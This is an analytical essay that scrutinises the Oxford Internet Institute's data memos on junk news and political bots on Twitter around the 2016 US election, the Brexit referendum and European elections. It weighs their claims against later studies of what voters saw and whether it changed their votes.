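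Howard and colleagues wrote of swing states "getting highly concentrated doses" of polarizing content, but the five highest scores were all in uncontested states, led by West Virginia (+0.47) and Montana (+0.45). Of the three states that Trump won most narrowly, Pennsylvania scored +0.12, Michigan scored +0.05, and Wisconsin scored −0.16, about 15 per cent below the national level.

Users reported their own locations, which adds to the uncertainty. Anyone who falsely claimed to live in Ohio counted as an Ohioan, including any foreign operator posing as a local. The memo also doesn't give the number of tweets per state, and in a small state a few users who tweeted often could have changed the score.

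The University of Oxford's 2017 press release, *‘Junk news’ concentrated in key US swing states before 2016 election*, said that swing-state voters "were exposed to" more junk news, although the memo measured sharing. The Benton Institute's summary of the press coverage, *Propaganda flowed heavily into battleground states around election, study says*, said the pattern suggested a coordinated effort aimed at pivotal voters. The index can't support that inference, because politically engaged people in Arizona may have shared more junk news than people in Iowa without anybody targeting them. The summary also states that junk news exceeded professional news in 12 battleground states. However, 12 is the number of swing states with index scores above zero, and the index does not compare junk news with professional news.

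The index also casts doubt on the Michigan benchmark. In the March memo, polarizing content made up 41 per cent of the state's relevant links. By September the team had revised its definitions and recoded the data, and Michigan's score of +0.05 implies a share of about 33.5 per cent. The September memo does not mention the change or give a new ratio of professional to junk news for the state.

Howard and colleagues reported one per cent more links to polarizing content than to professional news nationwide (259,342 to 256,752). Junk news alone accounted for 203,591 links, about four for every five professional ones. Bradshaw and colleagues found almost the same proportion in the larger national sample, with 486,446 junk links and 617,660 professional links, but their abstract gives "a 1:1 ratio of junk news to professionally produced news". That ratio holds only if WikiLeaks is included in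 junk news. They count it as junk news in their text but list it separately in their table. They also found that accounts above the 50-posts threshold posted about 15 per cent of the professional links and 27 per cent of the polarizing ones.

Other categories changed much more between the two publications. The September memo, which covers only tweets with a known state, has 121,323 links to parties and candidates. The article has 44,068, from a sample almost three times as large. Two fewer days of data can't explain the drop, so the team must have reclassified many sites. The largest category in the article was video and image sharing, with 505,560 links. Labelling these links by website doesn't show what the videos contained.

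### Comparing countries

The European memos found far less junk news relative to professional news:

| Sample | Professional links | Junk news links | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, November 2016 | 6,408 | 6,469 | 1:1 | Michigan memo |
| German presidency, February 2017 | 6,667 | 1,504 | 4.4:1 | Neudert and colleagues |
| French first round, March 2017 | 4,098 | 366 | 11.2:1 | First French memo |
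| French second round, April 2017 | 3,051 | 468 | 6.5:1 | Desigaud and colleagues |
| Britain, early May 2017 | 7,989 | 1,882 | 4.2:1 | Gallacher and colleagues |
| Britain, late May to June 2017 | 13,208 | 2,797 | 4.7:1 | Kaminska and colleagues |
| German parliament, September 2017 | 4,679 | 1,055 | 4.4:1 | Neudert and colleagues |

The Michigan sample includes only people who said they lived there, while the European samples include anyone who used the hashtags, wherever they lived. The article's American sample is a fairer comparison because Bradshaw and colleagues also selected it by hashtag alone. Its ratio is 1.3 to 1, still far below any of the European figures, so the gap between the United States and Europe is probably real, at least on Twitter and by the project's own standards.

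The differences within Europe are less reliable. The French first-round sample dates from five weeks before the vote, while the sample from between the rounds covers three days and uses a different set of hashtags. The two British samples come from the start of the campaign and from a week of television debates. Gallacher and colleagues wrote that British users shared worse information than German users, although junk news made up 12.6 per cent of relevant content in Britain and 12.5 per cent in Germany.

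The French ratios also depend on where coders drew the line between a partisan blog and a junk news site. In the first round, they put 725 links in the category for citizens and civil society, twice as many as in junk news. If they had classed half of those links as junk news, the ratio would have fallen from 11.2 to 5.6. In Germany, Neudert and colleagues classified 89 per cent of the September links automatically using the list of sources from February, so the identical ratios for the two months are not independent. That list included Junge Freiheit, a right-wing weekly newspaper whose editorial staff makes it a poor fit for a definition of junk news based on the absence of professional journalists.

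Later results varied just as much with the event. Around the State of the Union address in January 2018, Bradshaw and colleagues found 1.7 professional links for every polarizing one, and thought that users might be seeking better sources. But almost three quarters of the professional links came on the day of the speech, when major outlets were all covering it. That autumn, Marchal, Neudert and colleagues found more junk news than professional news in tweets about the midterm elections (*Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption on Social Media*, 2018).

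The project also studied the European Parliament elections of May 2019 and the British general election that December. For the British election, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Junk news declines on Twitter, but Facebook users still respond to disinformation* (2019) put junk news at less than 2 per cent of the news sources shared on Twitter. In both British samples from 2017, junk news made up about 10 per cent of all links, though the two percentages may not have the same base.

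## From Twitter traffic to claims about elections

For a tweet to affect an election, voters have to see it, and it has to change what some of them think or do. To decide the result, it also has to change enough votes. The data memos measured only what people and programs posted under certain hashtags. The researchers had no data on who read the tweets, what they believed or how they voted.

Several of the memos open with the claim that automation combined with propaganda "can significantly impact public opinion", though none of them includes a test of persuasion. Howard and Kollanyi were more careful in the Brexit note, admitting that the influence of political bots was difficult to judge. In December 2017, Narayanan and colleagues also acknowledged that most platforms revealed little about how much junk news they carried or how it affected users.

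### Press reports and testimony

Journalists easily confused sharing with exposure. The headline of Axios' *Twitter users shared more junk news than mainstream news during the election* is about sharing, but the article begins by saying that users "were served" more polarizing news than professional news. It then mentions that Hillary Clinton had often blamed Russian involvement and fake news for her loss. The swing-state memo that the article reported on has no evidence about why anybody voted as they did.

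When presenting the same results to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Bradshaw mostly described what was shared on Twitter. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Bradshaw stressed that the data came only from Twitter and said that users had spread the junk news "or maybe" bots had. But Bradshaw also said that the team had analysed "a couple of million tweets" from the 11 days leading up to the vote. The memo used about 22 million tweets, and the last three of its 11 days came after the election.

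Bradshaw also told the committee about the team's interviews with developers who had built political bots for party campaigns, evidence that the memos lack. A campaign would hire a large communications firm, which passed work to a specialist firm, and the specialist firm hired freelancers. Campaign finance law required reporting only two levels down, so the researchers found it hard to trace a bot back to a party. The interviews are better evidence that campaigns paid for bots than posting rates are, but they do not show whether the bots worked.

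Howard testified to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 1 August 2018, at an open hearing on foreign influence on social media. His written statement, *Testimony of Philip N. Howard, Oxford University* (2018), opens with a warning about "a significant amount of punditry and speculation" on the role and impact of influence operations. According to DemTech's *Phil Howard Provides Testimony for Senate Intelligence Committee* (2018), the news service McClatchy and the Times of India covered the testimony, and NBC and CBS mentioned it in reports on the hearing.

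### Russia and the Brexit referendum

In Britain, several prominent politicians worried about Russian accounts in the referendum debate. By late 2017, estimates in news reports, based on work at four universities, ranged from 54 to 150,000 accounts. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the Swansea University researchers behind the largest figure had not yet published anything that verified the link to Russia.

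The Oxford team searched its referendum archive for tweets from 2,897 accounts. The archive held 5,811,102 tweets by 1,112,403 users from 6–12 June and 17–23 June 2016. Twitter had attributed 2,752 of the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran social media accounts posing as ordinary Americans. Other analysts had identified 94 more, and the team found the remaining 51 in news reports. Only 105 of the 2,897 accounts had tweeted about the referendum, and their 15,964 tweets made up less than 0.3 per cent of the archive.

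The team also took a random tenth of the links and used a list of known websites to classify 87,169 of them automatically. Of these, 511 (0.6 per cent) led to Russian sources such as Russia Today and Sputnik, 3,650 to junk news and 55,719 to professional news. Junk news made up 5.2 per cent of relevant content, less than half its share in Britain a year later. About two fifths of the sampled links led to websites that were not on the list. Obscure websites were probably more common among these links, so the true share of junk news may have been higher.

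The results for YouTube links were different. The researchers drew a random tenth of the users and coded the 2,947 videos those users had shared. They found 359 junk news videos and only 234 from professional news organisations, although just 41 came from Russian sources.

Narayanan and colleagues concluded that Russian accounts had contributed little to the Twitter debate and that Russian news had not circulated widely. They added that some Russian accounts might remain undiscovered, and that Facebook or Instagram could have been different. The memo is still good evidence against the larger numbers in the press, at least for Twitter. One of these numbers, 13,493 accounts, came from work at City, University of London. It covered suspected bots of any origin, and Twitter linked only 1 per cent of them to Russia, according to Gorrell, Bakir and colleagues (2019), in *Partisanship, Propaganda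 and Post-Truth Politics*.

Gorrell and colleagues at the University of Sheffield had a larger collection, with 13.2 million tweets from the month before the vote. They compared Russian material with two disputed claims by British politicians. The Leave campaign said EU membership cost Britain £350 million a week, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who supported Remain, said leaving would cost each household £4,300 a year by 2030.

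| Material on Twitter before the referendum | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets by Vote Leave's account and retweets of them | 234,966 |
| Tweets by StrongerIn's account and retweets of them | 135,580 |
| Posts about the £350 million claim | 32,755 |
| Links to the RT and Sputnik websites | 30,096 |
| Tweets by four RT and Sputnik accounts and retweets of them | 7,103 |
| Tweets by Russian troll accounts | 3,200 |
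| Posts about the £4,300 claim | 2,404 |

According to their abstract, the two claims appeared in 4.6 times as many tweets as RT and Sputnik material. That ratio is for the £350 million claim alone (32,755 to 7,103), and it leaves out most links to the two outlets' websites. These links were almost as numerous as posts about the claim, so the comparison depends heavily on what counts as Russian material. By any of these counts, though, Russian material was a tiny part of the debate.

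People who posted the £350 million claim did not necessarily believe it. Gorrell and colleagues sorted users into Leave and Remain supporters by the hashtags at the end of their tweets and by public declarations of how they would vote. Among users who tweeted an image of the claim, they identified 5,369 Remain supporters and 4,950 Leave supporters, so many of these users were probably attacking it.

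### What voters saw

Several later studies tracked people instead of hashtags. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter registration records. They sampled tweets from all the accounts these voters followed, from August to early December 2016, to estimate which political links had appeared in each voter's feed. Like the Oxford team, they classified sources rather than individual stories, using a list of 300 websites that looked like news outlets but lacked their editorial standards.

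Five per cent of the political links in these feeds came from fake news sources, and 1 per cent of the voters accounted for 80 per cent of the exposures to them. Sharing was even more concentrated. About 16 accounts, or 0.1 per cent of the panel, did 80 per cent of it, and the typical account among them tweeted 71 times a day. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of these accounts were "cyborgs", which a person runs with some automation. These findings give some support to the Oxford team's interest in very active users.

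For the other 99 per cent of voters, fake news sources supplied an average of 1.18 per cent of the political links in their feeds, or 204 links in the last month of the campaign. People see only a fraction of what appears in their feeds, so Grinberg and colleagues estimated that the average voter saw about ten of them.

These numbers are far lower than those in the swing-state memo, in which junk news made up about a quarter of political links. One reason is that a hashtag sample gives the most weight to the users who post most. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 6.7 per cent of all political links the panel shared came from fake news sources. The two teams also used different lists of sites, and people who use campaign hashtags are probably more partisan than the average voter on Twitter.

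Grinberg and colleagues found slightly more exposure in swing states, which they noted was consistent with the Oxford memo. The difference was less than one percentage point and did not appear in every political group.

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler studied the whole web in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (2020), combining survey answers with records of the sites people visited. According to Inverse, fewer than half of more than 2,500 Americans had visited an untrustworthy site, and such sites accounted for 6 per cent of the news they read. In a 2018 version cited by Grinberg and colleagues, the share who visited such a site was lower, at 27 per cent in the final weeks of the campaign, and the most conservative tenth of people made 60 per cent of the visits.

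In both versions, most people's news came from elsewhere. The Oxford team had studied Twitter, but the University of Exeter's *Facebook “prominent gateway” to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election* reports that people were more likely to have been on Facebook than on Twitter, Google or webmail just before they visited an untrustworthy site. Moore and Dahlke (2023) repeated the study for the 2020 election. Older adults and conservatives were still the most likely to visit these sites, but their exposure had fallen since 2016, even though the new list of sites was more than three times as long.

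Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, analysed nearly 17 million tweets from the last 11 days before the second round of the French presidential election. The users who engaged with the "MacronLeaks" disinformation campaign against Emmanuel Macron were mostly foreigners who already followed the far right, so the campaign seems to have largely missed French voters. The Oxford memos on France would have counted these users along with the voters.

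### Effects on opinions and votes

Even people who see false political news may not change their vote. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) used experiments and observational data in *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. As their title indicates, people may come to believe a false story without their wider political attitudes changing much.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested for effects on votes. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, found out how they voted, and checked which posts from Russian accounts had appeared in their feeds in between. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one such post, but 1 per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the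 exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

People who received more of these posts did not move towards Trump, change their views on the issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The model's best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to +0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points). But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller. Clinton also needed to win other states.

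Eady and colleagues caution that their data are observational and that they did not study other platforms or the hacking of political opponents. The Russian operation may also have damaged trust in elections by causing alarm. Most junk news and most highly automated accounts were not Russian, so the study does not settle whether either changed votes.

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, give the best-known estimates of a large effect. They classified an account as a bot if it was new and very busy, or if it tweeted unusually often, at night or repetitively on most of the days it was active. They measured how human tweeting changed in the hours after bots tweeted. Each extra tweet from a pro-Leave bot preceded almost two extra tweets by human Leave supporters, while Remain supporters barely reacted. The response faded within a few hours.

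They used these results to simulate the debate without bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.76 per cent of human tweets that took a side were for Leave, and the simulation lowered this to 60.69 per cent. To turn tweets into votes, they compared British regions and found that a Leave share of tweets one point higher went with a Leave vote 0.54 points higher:

(62.76 − 60.69) × 0.54 = 1.12 percentage points for Leave

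This last step is the weak one, because people tweet what they already think. Regions with many Leave supporters will produce many Leave tweets even if those tweets don't add any Leave votes. The comparison also covers only 12 regions, and the slope on Gorodnichenko and colleagues' chart (0.51) has a standard error of 0.50, so there may be no relationship. They acknowledge that the comparison is not causal, but still suggest that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome.

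For the United States, the same method gives an effect of 3.62 points against Trump, because bots had raised the share of pro-Clinton tweets just before the vote. A 2018 draft gave 3.23 points, which the newspaper The National reported as part of Trump's vote. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) pointed out that the estimate favoured Clinton and called the evidence "pretty thin stuff".

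Pham and Talavera were at Swansea when they wrote the draft. The Oxford memo on Russia had summarised the Swansea research as indicating that bots "influenced the outcome of the Brexit referendum", with no warning about cause and effect. The memo also put the share of accounts that the Swansea team had classed as bots at 20 per cent, whereas the published article puts it at 0.24 per cent.

De Luca, Huning and Santos Monteiro (2021), in *Britain has had enough of experts?*, found that Twitter had, if anything, reduced the Leave vote. They compared electoral wards of about 5,000 residents, using 18 million tweets with known locations. Twitter users may differ from other voters in many ways, so they looked for differences in internet access that had nothing to do with politics. They used a ward's distance from its telephone exchange, which affects broadband quality, and unexpected internet outages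 in the weeks before the vote. By both methods, wards more exposed to Twitter voted Leave less. Neither measure was related to how the wards had voted in 2002 and 2003, before social media.

They attribute this to voters being more likely to dismiss pro-Leave messages as fake. They also cite Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2020), who found that Twitter had lowered the Republican vote in 2016. These estimates cover Twitter as a whole, so bots could still have won some votes for Leave or Trump. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Twitter won the referendum for Leave or the election for Trump.

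Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts argued in *Network Propaganda* (2018) that partisan media had mattered more than bots in the United States. According to Gorrell and colleagues, an earlier study by the same group attributed the advantage of pro-Trump media to cooperation among these outlets. Gorrell and colleagues saw signs of something similar in Britain. Among websites that one side's supporters linked to at least 30 times as often as the other side's did, those on the Leave side received 389,000 mentions and those on the Remain side about 70,000.

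The most popular of these one-sided sites belonged to the Express, a national newspaper, and the American site Breitbart came second. The press regulator also tended to uphold more complaints against British newspapers with more lopsided audiences. These figures are counts of posts too, so they do not show that the Express changed any votes. But they suggest that the Oxford method's failure to catch misleading newspaper stories mattered in practice.
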